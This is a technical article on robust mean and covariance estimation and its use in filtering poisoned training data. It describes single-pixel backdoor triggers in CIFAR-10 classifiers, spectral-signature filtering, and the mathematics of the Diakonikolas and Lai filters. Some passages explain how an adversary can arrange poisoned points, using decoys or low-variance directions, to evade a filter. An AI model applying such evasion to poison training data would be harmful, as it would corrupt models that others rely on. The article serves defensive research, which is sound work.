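# Robust mean and covariance estimation as the basis for filtering poisoned training data

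## Poisoned training data and the contamination model

Robust statistics is the study of estimates that stay accurate when part of the data is wrong. Its two basic problems are estimating the mean (the average of a population) and the covariance (how the population spreads around that average) from a sample in which an unknown minority of points does not belong to that population. The field goes back to work by John Tukey and Peter Huber in the early 1960s. Since 2018, researchers in machine learning security have used the same tools to find examples that an adversary has planted in a neural network's training data.

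### Backdoors

Data poisoning means tampering with a training set to change the model that somebody else will train on it. Neural networks often need more data than anyone can vet, which gives adversaries plenty of opportunity. Some poisoning attacks lower the model's accuracy. A backdoor attack instead makes the model err only on inputs that contain a trigger, a pattern chosen by the adversary. Ordinary test data do not contain the trigger, so testing on them does not reveal the backdoor.

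*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) illustrates the attack on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with 5,000 training images for each of ten labels. The adversary takes photographs of planes, turns one pixel near the bottom right grey, labels the pictures "bird" and adds them to the training set. A person could mistake the pixel for part of a cloud. A network trained on this set still classifies ordinary test images with 92–93% accuracy, the same as after clean training, but it usually classifies planes with the grey pixel as birds.

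The adversary can see the training data and knows the network's architecture and training algorithm, but does not train the network. The adversary needs only a few poisoned examples. Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 to the 5,000 clean images of the target label. They counted a backdoor as successful when the attack success rate, the share of triggered test images that receive the target label, reached roughly 90%. Their single-pixel examples needed 500 poisoned images, while many other triggers worked with 250. They report these amounts as 5% and 10% of the clean images. From here on, "poison rate" (ε) means the poisoned fraction of all examples under the label, which is 4.8% for 250 images and 9.1% for 500.

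### The filtering procedure

The defence that Tran and colleagues proposed has five steps, and most of the later defences based on robust statistics keep its outline.

1. Train a network on the suspect data as they stand.
2. Run every training example through the network and record its representation, the vector of activations that a chosen layer produces. A late layer works best.
3. Take the examples under one label at a time and give each a score for how far it departs from the rest.
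4. Delete the examples with the highest scores. Tran and colleagues delete 1.5 times as many as their upper bound on the number of poisoned ones.
5. Retrain from a random start on what remains.

In one of their attacks on the label "bird", with 500 poisoned images, the attack success rate was 89.8% before filtering. Filtering removed all but seven of the poisoned images, and after retraining the rate was 1.5%, against 1.2% for a network trained without poisoned images. Because the defender does not know which label the adversary chose, the procedure runs on all ten and also discards hundreds of clean images under each. Accuracy on ordinary test images did not fall in this case (92.3% before, 92.7% after).

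Tran and colleagues also tried their score on the raw images, where it failed because photographs of birds differ from one another by far more than one pixel. The score works on the network's representations because training amplifies the trigger. The grey pixel alone predicts the label "bird", so the network comes to represent it strongly. When the poisoned planes were added to the birds, the mean representation under the label moved by 6.2 units, although its length hardly changed (from 78.75 to 78.86). The largest singular value of the centred representations, which grows with their spread in the widest direction, rose from 1,194 to 1,613.

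How well the filter works depends on the score in step 3. Tran and colleagues computed this score from the mean and covariance of the contaminated data. SPECTRE, which Hayase, Kong, Somani and Oh published in 2021, uses a robust estimate of the covariance instead.

### Mean, covariance and distance

Let x₁, …, xₙ be n points with d coordinates each. Their mean μ is the average of the points, and their covariance matrix is

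Σ = (1/n) Σᵢ (xᵢ − μ)(xᵢ − μ)ᵀ,

where the Σᵢ on the right denotes a sum over the points. For any direction v of length one, the number vᵀΣv is the variance of the data along v. An eigenvector of Σ is a direction that the matrix stretches without turning, Σv = λv, and the factor λ, its eigenvalue, is the variance in that direction. The top eigenvector is the one with the largest eigenvalue, so it points along the data's greatest spread.

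Suppose a cloud of points on a map is centred on a town, with a standard deviation of 10 km from east to west and 1 km from north to south. It looks like a long, thin ellipse. The top eigenvector of its covariance matrix points east, with eigenvalue 100, and the other points north, with eigenvalue 1. A point 10 km east of the town is quite ordinary for this cloud, while a point 5 km north is very unusual, even though it is closer to the town.

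Mahalanobis distance captures the difference. It measures distance in standard deviations of the data, by the formula

√((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)),

and gives 1 for the eastern point and 5 for the northern one. Whitening reaches the same result by changing the map: it replaces each x with Σ^(−1/2)(x − μ). Here that squeezes the east–west axis by a factor of ten, the ellipse becomes a round disc, and the northern point sits plainly outside it.

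The calculation needs the mean and covariance of the clean data, but a defender has only the mixture of clean and poisoned points. Suppose that an adversary puts one tenth of all points at the spot 5 km north. The computed mean moves north by half a kilometre, and the computed north–south variance rises from 1 to 3.15. The poisoned spot is then only about 2.5 standard deviations from the computed mean, whereas it is 5 from the clean mean when measured with the clean variance. A robust estimator is meant to prevent this distortion.

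### Two models of contamination

To prove anything about such an estimator one has to fix what the adversary may do. Huber's model of 1964 is a mixture,

P = (1 − ε)D + εN.

Each data point comes from the clean distribution D with probability 1 − ε and, with probability ε, from a distribution N that the adversary picks. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019) stress in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* that this adversary can only add points and does so without seeing the sample.

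The stronger model, ε-corruption, starts with n clean draws from D. The adversary inspects all of them and replaces any εn with arbitrary points. Kamath (2024), in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*, calls this strong contamination and distinguishes it by the adversary's ability to see the data first and to remove points. Even without adding points, deleting the top 5% of a large sample from a standard normal distribution lowers the mean by about 0.11 standard deviations and leaves no anomalous points to find.

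Huber's mixture models an adversary who only adds examples, such as one who adds pictures of planes to those of birds. It is only an approximate model of the adversary of Tran and colleagues, who may look at the training data before choosing what to add. An adversary who overwrites existing bird pictures both removes and adds examples. A guarantee proved for ε-corruption covers all of these cases. In *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection*, for example, Dong, Hopkins and Li (2019) prove their results for ε-corruption and note that their algorithms also work in the milder mixture model.

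Even under the milder model, an error of order ε is unavoidable, however much data the estimator has. If two normal distributions have the same covariance and their means are a distance of order ε apart, the adversary can mix a different noise distribution into each so that the two mixtures are identical. No estimator can then determine which mean is the true one. The question for the rest of this section is whether an estimator can come close to this minimum error when d is large.

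### Simple remedies in many dimensions

In one dimension, the median can estimate the mean of normal data despite contamination, whereas a single point placed far enough away can move the sample mean anywhere. If 5% of the data lie arbitrarily far to the right of a standard normal sample, the median moves only to the 52.6th percentile of the clean data, an error of 0.066 standard deviations. In general, with n points and a contaminated fraction ε, the median's error is of order 1/√n + ε, where the first term is ordinary sampling noise.

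The natural extension is to take the median of each coordinate separately. *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2019; first version 2016) lists this among the plausible approaches that fail. An error of order ε in each of d coordinates adds up, by Pythagoras, to a distance of order ε√d. The adversary can cause this by placing all the outliers far out along the diagonal, which shifts every coordinate's median at once. With 10,000 coordinates and the 5% contamination above, an error of 0.066 in each coordinate becomes a total error of 6.6.

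A more refined candidate is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the data, which computers can find quickly. *Agnostic Estimation of Mean and Covariance* (Lai, Rao and Vempala, 2016) shows that its error can also be of order ε√d, for roughly the following reason. At the geometric median, the unit vectors pointing towards the data sum to zero. Outliers in a common direction add about ε to the average unit vector in that direction. The clean points must offset this, but they lie at a distance of about √d, so moving the estimate by δ changes their average unit vector by only about δ/√d. The two contributions cancel when δ is about ε√d.

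Perhaps the most obvious remedy, discarding points that lie too far out and averaging the rest, gives little protection in high dimensions. Almost all clean points from a d-dimensional normal distribution with variance one in every direction lie at a distance close to √d from the mean, so the cut-off cannot be much smaller than √d without discarding most of the clean data. An adversary can place the outliers just inside the cut-off, all on the same side, and Diakonikolas and Kane point out that this again moves the mean by order ε√d.

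Outliers that share a much smaller shift are even harder to catch by their distance from the mean. Suppose d is 10,000 and the poisoned points look like clean ones except for a common displacement of 10 in one direction. Clean points lie about 100 from the mean, give or take 0.7, and the poisoned points lie about 100.5 from it, well within the normal range. Along the shared direction, however, the poisoned points are ten standard deviations from the mean, and at a poison rate of 5% they move the mean by 0.5, ten times ε. Tran and colleagues had the same difficulty in their network, where the lengths of clean and poisoned representations differed somewhat but overlapped too much to separate the two groups.

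The Tukey median, which Tukey proposed in 1975, is a classical estimator that avoids the growth with dimension. The depth of a point θ is the smallest share of the data that lies on one side of any flat boundary through θ, and the Tukey median is the deepest point. Chen, Gao and Ren (2015), in *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model*, proved that its error under Huber's model is of order √(d/n) + ε, and that no estimator can improve on this by more than a constant factor. They also found that the coordinate-wise median tolerates about √n outliers before its error exceeds the ordinary sampling noise of clean data, while the Tukey median tolerates about √(dn).

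Finding the Tukey median is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the size of the problem. The direct method takes a one-dimensional median along each of a fine grid of directions and combines the answers, but the number of directions grows exponentially with the dimension d. For d = 64, 2^d is about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. Faster approximations exist, but they lose accuracy as the dimension rises.

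Robust covariance estimation had the same problem. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) describes the minimum volume ellipsoid, the smallest ellipsoid that encloses a set share of the data, as robust but hard to compute. Chen and colleagues devised a counterpart of Tukey's depth for covariance matrices that achieves the best possible error, and recommended it in practice for up to ten dimensions.

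According to Kamath, every method before 2016 had either a running time exponential in the dimension d or an error that grew as a power of d. Huber complained in 1997 that the robust methods of the time could not handle a regression on a 2,000 by 50 matrix. Among polynomial-time methods, the best guarantee that Lai and colleagues knew of was the geometric median's, with an error of order ε√d, where ε is the fraction of bad points. An error of ε√d stays below one standard deviation only while ε is below 1/√d, which in 10,000 dimensions is one bad point in a hundred.

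## Estimating a mean from corrupted data, 2016–2017

In April 2016 two groups independently published the first polynomial-time estimators whose error does not grow as a power of the dimension d. Diakonikolas and colleagues estimated the mean of normal data with a known covariance to within order ε√(log(1/ε)), whatever the dimension. Lai and colleagues obtained an error of order ε√(log d), which grows very slowly with d. At ε = 0.05 and d = 10,000, ignoring constant factors, the geometric median's error of ε√d is 5 standard deviations, while the two new rates give 0.09 and 0.15.

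### Why a shifted mean leaves excess variance

Clean points are those that remain from the original sample, and bad points are those the adversary inserted. If no bad point is far enough away to stand out, many of them must lie in the same direction to move the mean, because errors in random directions cancel. These points also raise the variance along that direction, and a computer can quickly find the direction of largest variance.

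The argument needs only one identity. Let a fraction ε of the points be bad, and let Δ be the vector from the mean of the clean points to the mean of the bad ones. The mean of the whole set then lies εΔ away from the clean mean, and its covariance is

Σ_all = (1 − ε)Σ_clean + εΣ_bad + ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ.

The last term arises because the two groups have different centres. It adds ε(1 − ε)|Δ|² to the variance along Δ and nothing at right angles to it. The spread of the bad points among themselves, Σ_bad, can only add more. So if the bad points move the mean by m = ε|Δ|, they add at least (1 − ε)m²/ε to the variance in that direction. A smaller group has to add more variance to move the mean by the same amount. To move it by 0.5, a group of 5% adds at least 4.75, and a group of 1% adds at least 24.75.

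In the earlier example of a cloud in 10,000 dimensions, 5% of the points are poisoned and share a displacement of length 10, which moves the mean by 0.5. With unlimited data, the variance along the displacement rises from 1 to 1 + 0.05 × 0.95 × 10² = 5.75 and stays at 1 in every perpendicular direction, so the top eigenvector of the covariance matrix is exactly the direction of the displacement. Squared distances from the clean mean are much less useful for detecting the poison, because they average only 100 more for poisoned points than for clean ones, against a standard deviation of about 141.

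If each poisoned point had been displaced by 10 in its own random direction, the variance would have risen by only 0.0005 in each direction, and the mean would have stayed where it was. Diakonikolas and Kane conclude that an estimator of the mean has to find only the outliers that together shift the mean, and can leave the others in.

### Stability of the clean points

The identity contains the covariance of the clean points, which the defender cannot observe. The adversary can also influence it, because ε-corruption allows the deletion of clean points. A proof therefore needs a clean sample that stays well behaved whichever small part of it goes missing. Diakonikolas and Kane call this property stability. Let S be a set of draws from a distribution with mean μ and identity covariance. S is (ε, δ)-stable if two conditions hold for every direction v of length one and for every subset S′ that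 keeps at least a share 1 − ε of S:

- the average of v·(x − μ) over S′ is at most δ in absolute value;
- the average of (v·(x − μ))² over S′ differs from 1 by at most δ²/ε.

For a large standard normal sample and ε = 0.05, the worst deletion for the first condition removes the top 5% of points and shifts the mean by 0.11. The worst deletion for the second removes the 5% with the largest absolute values and lowers the variance by 0.24, to 0.76. A δ of 0.11 satisfies both conditions, since 0.11²/0.05 is 0.24.

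How small δ can be depends on the tails of the distribution. A distribution is sub-Gaussian if its tails fall off at least as fast as a normal distribution's in every direction. If such a distribution has identity covariance, a sample of order d/ε² points is, with high probability, stable for a δ of order ε√(log(1/ε)). If the variance is only known to be at most one in every direction, about d/ε points (up to logarithmic factors) give a δ of order √ε. δ²/ε is then a constant, so the second condition requires little more than bounded variance.

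The central lemma assumes that T is an ε-corrupted version of an (ε, δ)-stable set and that the largest eigenvalue of T's covariance is at most 1 + λ. Under these assumptions, the mean of T is within O(δ + √(ελ)) of the true mean.

To prove it, look at the variance of T along Δ. It is at most 1 + λ by assumption. By the identity and the second stability condition it is at least

(1 − ε)(1 − δ²/ε) + ε(1 − ε)|Δ|².

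Solving for |Δ| gives a bound of order δ/ε + √(λ/ε). The bad points move the mean by ε|Δ|, which is of order δ + √(ελ), and the adversary's deletions add at most δ by the first stability condition. A defender can compute the eigenvalue in the lemma from the corrupted data alone. If it is small, the defender can trust the ordinary average, provided that the clean data are stable.

### The filter

If the eigenvalue is large, some points must be removed. Diakonikolas and colleagues do this with an algorithm they call a filter. For normal data with identity covariance, it runs as follows.

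1. Discard any points whose distance from the rest is far greater than clean data could produce.
2. Compute the mean and covariance of the remaining points, and the top eigenvector v with its eigenvalue.
3. If the eigenvalue exceeds 1 by no more than a constant times ε log(1/ε), stop and return the mean.
4. Otherwise project all points on v. Find a distance from the mean beyond which there are clearly more points than a normal distribution would put there, and delete every point beyond it.
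5. Return to step 2 with the points that are left.

The threshold in step 3 follows from the lemma. With λ of order ε log(1/ε), the term √(ελ) is of order ε√(log(1/ε)), the same as δ, so a lower threshold would not improve the guarantee.

Step 4 compares the data with the tail of the normal distribution. At most a share 2exp(−T²/2) of a standard normal population lies more than T from its mean. The filter searches for a T at which the share of points more than T + 3√(ελ) from the mean along v exceeds 8exp(−T²/2) plus a small allowance for sampling noise. The 3√(ελ) term is needed because the bad points have shifted the measured mean. In the example it is about 1.5. At T = 4, 8exp(−T²/2) is 0.27%, but 5% of the points lie more than 5.5 from the mean, because the poisoned points are around 9.5 from it. The filter deletes them and loses almost no clean points. In the next round the variance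 is 1 in every direction, so the filter stops.

A suitable T always exists when the filter reaches step 4. If there were none, the tail of the whole data set along v would be close to normal at every distance. Corrupted points making up a share ε of the data could then add at most order ε log(1/ε) to the variance, but the filter reaches step 4 only when the excess is larger than that.

The filter deletes more bad points than clean ones in every round. More than 8exp(−T²/2) of all points lie beyond the chosen distance, while the clean points beyond it make up at most about 2exp(−T²/2) of all points, so at least about three quarters of the deleted points are bad. The total number of clean points lost therefore never exceeds the initial number of bad points. The remaining clean points still form a large subset of a stable set, so the lemma applies to them in every round. The process also has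 to end, because the variance cannot exceed the threshold once the bad points are gone.

Diakonikolas and Kane point to earlier work on learning linear separators that looked along the top eigenvector and deleted only the points that were certain to be bad. This cautious cut-off leaves so many bad points in the data that the error grows with the logarithm of the dimension.

### Down-weighting when the tails are unknown

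If the defender knows only a bound on the variance, the filter has no normal tail to compare the data with. It can instead score each point by centring it and squaring its projection on the top eigenvector, v. Tran and colleagues later applied this spectral score to images. The average score equals the variance along v. Dong and colleagues explain that the clean points can contribute only about 1 to this average, so when it is much larger than 1, the bad points must account for most of the total.

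In the example, the average score is 5.75, of which the clean points contribute 1.19 and the poisoned points 4.56. If the filter lowers each point's weight in proportion to its score, it removes 3.8 times as much weight in total from the poisoned points as from the clean ones, even though only 5% of the points are poisoned.

Deleting each point with a probability proportional to its score has the same effect on average as down-weighting. It can go wrong by chance, but Diakonikolas and Kane bound this risk by tracking the number of bad points still present plus the number of clean points already deleted. This total does not rise on average from one round to the next and cannot be negative, so the chance that it ever reaches three times its starting value is at most one in three. They also see practical advantages in random deletion, which usually finishes in a few rounds on real data, whereas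 down-weighting may bring only one point's weight to zero in each round.

All these filters examine one direction per round. An adversary who spreads the bad points over many perpendicular directions can force up to d rounds, so filtering n points takes time proportional to nd², up to logarithmic factors. Dong and colleagues removed this bottleneck in 2019 by using scores that cover many directions at once.

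### The method of Lai, Rao and Vempala

Lai and colleagues started from a different difficulty, which is that the top eigenvector may not point along the shift of the mean. In the running example, the adversary could use a tenth of the poisoned points, 0.5% of the data, as decoys, placing half at +100 and half at −100 along some other direction. Their effects on the mean cancel, but they raise the variance in their direction to about 51. The other poisoned points still move the mean by 0.45, but the variance along their direction is only about 5.3, so the top eigenvector points along the decoys' direction instead. The filter handles this case by deleting the decoys in one round and finding the shift in the next.

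Lai and colleagues avoid depending on any single eigenvector. Their algorithm first removes or downweights points that lie too far out. This limits the total variance that bad points can add across all directions, so they can inflate it in only a few. The variance must then be close to its clean value in the half of the space where the data vary least, and the ordinary mean is accurate there for the same reason as in the lemma. The algorithm keeps the mean for this half, projects the data onto the other half and repeats. When only one dimension is left, it takes the median.

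With 10,000 dimensions this takes about 13 halvings. Each leaves an error of order ε, and these errors are orthogonal, so by the Pythagorean theorem the total error in d dimensions is of order ε√(log d). The authors report that their program takes at most a couple of seconds on a laptop for 5,000 points in 500 dimensions.

Diakonikolas and colleagues also gave a second algorithm, which searches for weights on the points instead of deleting points in rounds. No weight may be much larger than 1/n, and the weighted covariance must have no large eigenvalue. The search uses the ellipsoid method of convex optimisation, which runs in polynomial time but is slow, and practical work has mostly used the filter.

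### Error rates and their limits

Diakonikolas and Kane collect the following rates, which show how the error depends on what the defender knows about the clean data. The rates omit constant factors, and the sample sizes also omit logarithmic factors.

| Clean data | Error from corruption | Value at ε = 0.05 | Sample size needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance at most 1 in every direction | √ε | 0.22 | d/ε |
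| Identity covariance, bounded fourth moments | ε^(3/4) | 0.11 | d/ε^(3/2) |
| Identity covariance, sub-Gaussian | ε√(log(1/ε)) | 0.09 | d/ε² |

"Bounded fourth moments" means the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, along any direction, is below a constant. This allows heavier tails than the sub-Gaussian condition.

With n points in d dimensions, sampling noise adds an error of order √(d/n), as it would without an adversary. Dong and colleagues give the combined error from corruption and sampling as √ε + √(d/n) for data with bounded covariance, up to logarithmic factors in the second term, and as ε√(log(1/ε)) + √(d/n) for sub-Gaussian data with identity covariance. In 10,000 dimensions, reducing the sampling term to 0.05 takes about four million points.

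No estimator that works for every distribution in the class can improve on these rates by more than a constant factor. A small example proves this for bounded covariance. Suppose 95% of a population lies at 0 and 5% at 4.47, so that its mean is 0.22, or √0.05, and its variance is 0.95. An adversary who may replace 5% of the sample can move the outlying points to 0. The result looks the same as a sample from a population that lies entirely at 0, so no estimator can determine whether the true mean is 0 or 0.22. Lai and colleagues prove the limit ε^(3/4) for bounded fourth moments with a similar pair of distributions. For sub-Gaussian data, the two distributions may differ only in thinner tails, so the means that the adversary can make indistinguishable are closer together.

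For exactly normal data, whether a fast algorithm can match the Tukey median's smaller error of order ε depends on the adversary. According to Diakonikolas and Kane, a more elaborate filter achieves order ε against an adversary who only adds points. Against full ε-corruption, statistical query algorithms, which use the data only through estimated averages, need more than polynomial time to improve on ε√(log(1/ε)). This is strong evidence, though not proof, that fast algorithms cannot avoid the extra factor of √(log(1/ε)), which is 1.7 at ε = 0.05.

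### Why a known covariance matters

The difference between √ε and ε√(log(1/ε)) is larger, and is mostly due to how precisely the variance of the clean data is known. If that variance is known to be exactly 1 in every direction, even a moderate excess is a sign of bad points. With only an upper bound of 1, bad points can go undetected in directions where the clean data vary less.

Suppose the clean variance along some direction is 0.25, and 5% of the points are poisoned and share a displacement of 3.9 along it. The poisoned points lie almost eight clean standard deviations from the centre, yet the total variance in that direction is only 0.97, within the permitted range. The mean moves by 0.195, and a filter that relies on the upper bound is not triggered. A defender who knew the clean covariance would see that the variance had nearly quadrupled.

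The constants in the algorithms widen the gap. In *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical*, by Diakonikolas and colleagues, the filter for bounded covariance stops as soon as the largest eigenvalue is at most 9, if the clean variance is at most 1. That eigenvalue is 5.75 in the running example, so the filter would stop at once, leave every poisoned point in the data, and return a mean that is off by 0.5. This error is consistent with the filter's guarantee, because √ε is 0.22 and the constant in front of it is larger than 2. But the result is poor for a defender who wants to remove the poisoned examples, since the filter for identity covariance removes almost all of them in one round.

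If the covariance is known but isn't the identity, the defender can whiten the data to make it so. If the covariance is unknown, the defender can try to estimate it robustly from the same data. Diakonikolas and colleagues showed that this works for normal data with an error still nearly proportional to ε, but the required sample size grows with d² instead of d. For sub-Gaussian data in general, Dong and colleagues noted in 2019 that there was evidence that no efficient algorithm can improve on an error of order √ε without knowing the covariance.

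### Tests on synthetic and genetic data

Diakonikolas and colleagues also tested the filters, on a laptop with 8 GB of memory. A direct implementation of the 2016 algorithm removed no outliers in many realistic settings, because the constants needed for the proof are too conservative. They made two main changes. The filter now measures distances from the median of the projections, because outliers shift the median less than the mean. It also adjusts its tail formula by trial until it removes a fraction between ε/2 and 3ε/2 of the points. This second change improved accuracy a great deal, but it requires the user to know ε.

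In the test of mean estimation, 90% of the points came from a normal distribution with identity covariance and 10% from a noise distribution. The dimension ranged from 100 to 400, with 1,000 points per dimension. The average of the clean points alone then has an error of about 0.03 whatever the dimension, and the experiment measured how much error each method added to that. The added error grew with the dimension for the plain average, for discarding distant points, for the geometric median and for RANSAC, which fits many small random subsamples and keeps the best fit. The method of Lai and colleagues did much better. The filter did best, and its total error was almost the same as that of the clean average. Other noise distributions gave the same pattern.

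A second test compared covariance estimates in 10 to 100 dimensions, with 5% noise and 200 points per dimension. The error was the distance between the identity matrix and the estimated covariance after whitening with the true covariance. In the higher dimensions, the filter added about 0.0001 to the error from using only the clean points, while the method of Lai and colleagues added between 0.1 and 2.

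These results are far better than the worst-case bounds, partly because the noise in the tests came from fixed distributions, as in Huber's mixture model. The theory covers a harder case, in which an adversary has inspected the sample and knows the filter.

The test on real data used the genomes of 1,387 Europeans. A 2008 study had shown that plotting these people along the two directions of largest genetic variance roughly reproduces a map of Europe. Diakonikolas and colleagues took a 20-dimensional version of the data, rotated it at random and added artificial points. The added points ruined the map, and discarding distant points did not restore it, but the filter recovered most of it. Among the other methods, only the one by Lai and colleagues produced a meaningful picture, and it was somewhat more skewed. The comparison is by eye because the population's true covariance is unknown.

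The filter removed most of the artificial points, but also some points representing real people, particularly those from Eastern Europe and Turkey. Only four people in the data came from Turkey. Diakonikolas and colleagues consider it reasonable to treat such points as outliers in a mostly Western European sample. In a training set, the same behaviour is a problem because a small group of unusual but correctly labelled images can create excess variance just as poisoned images do, and the filter cannot distinguish between them.

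## Estimating a covariance from corrupted data, 2016–2020

The more accurate mean filter needs whitened data, so a defender has to estimate the covariance from the same corrupted sample. The two groups that solved robust mean estimation in 2016 also gave the first polynomial-time methods for the covariance. The same principle applies, because a small group of bad points can distort the estimated variances only by distorting the fourth powers of the data much more, and a computer can search for that distortion.

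### Error relative to the true covariance

In the earlier example of a cloud of points around a town, the variance is 100 from east to west and 1 from north to south. An estimate of 101 for the east–west variance is nearly perfect. An estimate of 2 for the north–south variance is off by the same amount, but it is twice the true value, and whitening with it would hide many northern outliers. The usual measure of error therefore compares the estimate Σ̂ with the true covariance Σ in relative terms:

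‖I − Σ^(−1/2) Σ̂ Σ^(−1/2)‖_F.

Here I is the identity matrix, and ‖·‖_F is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The product in the formula is the estimate after whitening with the true covariance, so a perfect estimate has zero error. The estimate of 101 has an error of 0.01, and the estimate of 2 an error of 1.

If the error is η, the estimated variance in every direction is between 1 − η and 1 + η times the true variance. Clean data whitened with Σ̂ then have a variance between 1/(1 + η) and 1/(1 − η) in every direction, or between 0.87 and 1.18 for η = 0.15. The typical error is smaller because the Frobenius norm combines the errors of all directions. If 100 perpendicular directions share an error of 0.15 equally, each is off by 0.015.

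Li and Ye (2020) explain in *Robust Gaussian Covariance Estimation in Nearly-Matrix Multiplication Time* that when this relative error is small, it also equals, up to constant factors, the total variation distance between the true and estimated normal distributions. That distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. Some algorithms guarantee only that ‖Σ̂ − Σ‖_F is at most a small multiple of the largest eigenvalue of Σ. If that multiple is 0.15, the permitted error for the town is 15, and the estimated north–south variance could be 16 instead of 1. Li and Ye consider such a guarantee statistically meaningless.

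### Why fourth moments matter

Suppose for now that the clean data have mean zero. Their covariance is then the average of xxᵀ, the matrix of products of every pair of coordinates, so estimating it is the same as estimating the mean of a vector of d² products. A mean filter could be run on these vectors, but an accurate one requires the covariance of the products. That covariance depends on the averages of products of four coordinates, known as fourth moments. In general, the covariance of the data does not determine the fourth moments.

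For normal data with mean zero, the covariance determines the variance of any quadratic expression in the data. In one dimension, if x has variance σ², then x² has mean σ² and variance 2σ⁴. In d dimensions, if x is standard normal and A is a symmetric matrix with Frobenius norm one, then xᵀAx has variance 2. Cheng, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2019) show in *Faster Algorithms for High-Dimensional Robust Covariance Estimation* that if x is still normal with mean zero but its covariance is only within τ of the identity in every direction, the variance of xᵀAx is within 6τ of 2.

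The identity behind the mean filter also applies to squared projections. If 5% of points raise the average squared projection along some direction from 1 to 1.5, they add at least 4.75 to the variance of the squared projections, which is normally about 2.

The method depends much more than the mean filter does on the clean data being normally distributed. If a clean coordinate instead has a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, the variance of its square is 2.5 times the value for normal data. A filter that assumes normal data would flag this extra variance as corruption and start deleting clean points.

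### The covariance filter

Checking the squares along one direction at a time is not enough. In one synthetic test, Diakonikolas and colleagues drew the clean points from a standard normal distribution and put all the noise points, 5% of the data, exactly at the origin. These points lower the estimated variance by 5% in every direction, which in 100 dimensions adds up to a relative error of 0.5. Zero is an ordinary value along any single direction, but the squared length of a point distinguishes noise from clean data. It is about 100 for clean points, with a standard deviation of 14, and 0 for noise.

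The filter therefore searches over all even polynomials of degree 2, which are quadratic functions without linear terms. Examples are the square of a point's projection onto one direction, the product of two of its coordinates, and its squared length.

1. Compute Σ′, the average of xxᵀ over the current points.
2. Whiten each point with this estimate, y = Σ′^(−1/2)x. If the squared length of any whitened point is far greater than normal data could produce, delete such points and return to step 1.
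3. Consider all polynomials p(y) = (yᵀAy − tr A)/√2, where A is symmetric with Frobenius norm one and tr A is the sum of its diagonal entries. Find the one with the largest average square over the data. For standard normal data this average would be 1 for every such polynomial.
4. If the largest average square exceeds 1 by no more than a constant times ε log²(1/ε), stop and return Σ′.
5. Otherwise compute p for every point and take the median. Find a distance from the median beyond which there are clearly more points than normal data would put there, delete the points in that tail, and return to step 1.

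Step 3 again finds a top eigenvector. The filter writes the d² pairwise products of each whitened point's coordinates as a vector and forms the d² × d² matrix of the coordinates' fourth moments. The top eigenvector of this matrix, reshaped into a d × d matrix, is A.

Step 5 must allow for longer tails than the mean filter does. The probability that a squared normal variable exceeds a large value T falls roughly like exp(−T/2), much more slowly than the normal tail. The 2016 version of the filter therefore compares the data with 12exp(−T) plus a small allowance. The longer tails also explain the squared logarithm in step 4, since bad points can contribute a larger excess without standing out from the clean ones.

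Diakonikolas and colleagues proved that, given enough samples from a normal distribution with mean zero, of which a small fraction ε has been corrupted, the filter achieves

‖I − Σ^(−1/2) Σ̂ Σ^(−1/2)‖_F = O(ε log(1/ε))

with a probability of at least 9/10. The error does not depend on the dimension or on how elongated the clean data are. At ε = 0.05, ε log(1/ε) is 0.15. If the constant in front were 1, clean data whitened with the estimate would have a variance between 0.87 and 1.18 in every direction, whatever the adversary did. The theorem does not specify the constant.

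### A numerical case

Suppose a sample contains 1,000 points around the town, of which 950 are clean. The other 50 have ordinary east–west positions, but half lie 5 km north of the town and half 5 km south, so the mean does not move. Ignoring sampling noise, the east–west variance remains 100. The north–south variance rises from 1 to 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 25 = 2.2, a relative error of 1.2.

Whitening with this inflated covariance puts the bad points 3.4 units from the centre instead of 5, but the fourth powers still reveal them. If the north–south coordinate were normal with variance 2.2, its average fourth power would be 3 × 2.2² = 14.5. The actual average is 0.95 × 3 + 0.05 × 625 = 34.1.

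The filter finds this with the polynomial p = (y₂² − 1)/√2, where y₂ is the whitened north–south coordinate. This polynomial has the largest average square, 3.02 instead of 1. Its value is 7.3 at every bad point, and its median over all points is −0.5. With T = 6, the formula 12exp(−T) allows 3% of the points to have values more than T from the median, but 5% do, so the filter deletes them. This removes all 50 bad points and probably none of the 950 clean ones, since a clean point would have to lie at least about 4.4 km north or south of the town to be deleted. The next estimate has variances of 100 and 1, and the filter stops.

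The version of the filter with the best proven sample size would have failed here. To keep the proof simple for moderate tails, it never deletes a point whose value is within 10 log(1/ε) of the median. At ε = 0.05 this distance is 30, so the filter would keep the bad points, which are only 7.9 away. This does not contradict the theorem, which covers only sufficiently small ε and does not specify the constant. The failure shows why Diakonikolas and colleagues had to tune the tail formula in their experiments. They found this tuning especially important for the covariance.

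### When the mean is also unknown

The covariance filter assumes a mean of zero, but a defender usually does not know the mean. Subtracting one data point from another solves this by cancelling the unknown mean. The full procedure has four steps.

1. Split the data into two halves, pair each point in one half with a point in the other, and divide the difference of each pair by √2. For clean pairs, the results have mean zero and covariance Σ.
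2. Run the covariance filter on the differences to obtain Σ̂.
3. Whiten all the original points with Σ̂ and run the mean filter for identity covariance.
4. Multiply the resulting mean by Σ̂^(1/2) to return it to the original coordinates.

Pairing the points can double the contamination rate, since one bad point spoils a pair. If 5% of the points are bad, at most 10% of the pairs are, and random pairing gives 9.75% on average. The value of ε log(1/ε) rises from 0.15 at 5% to 0.23 at 10%. The mean filter in step 3 uses the original points, so its contamination rate is still 5%.

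Pairing also turns a shift of the mean into an inflated variance, which the covariance filter can detect. Suppose 5% of the points share a displacement of length 10, as in the running example of the previous section. In 9.5% of random pairs, exactly one point is displaced, and the difference is shifted by 7.07 in one direction or the other. When both points are displaced, the shift cancels. The mixed pairs add 0.095 × 7.07² = 4.75 to the variance, the same amount the displaced points added to the variance of the original data.

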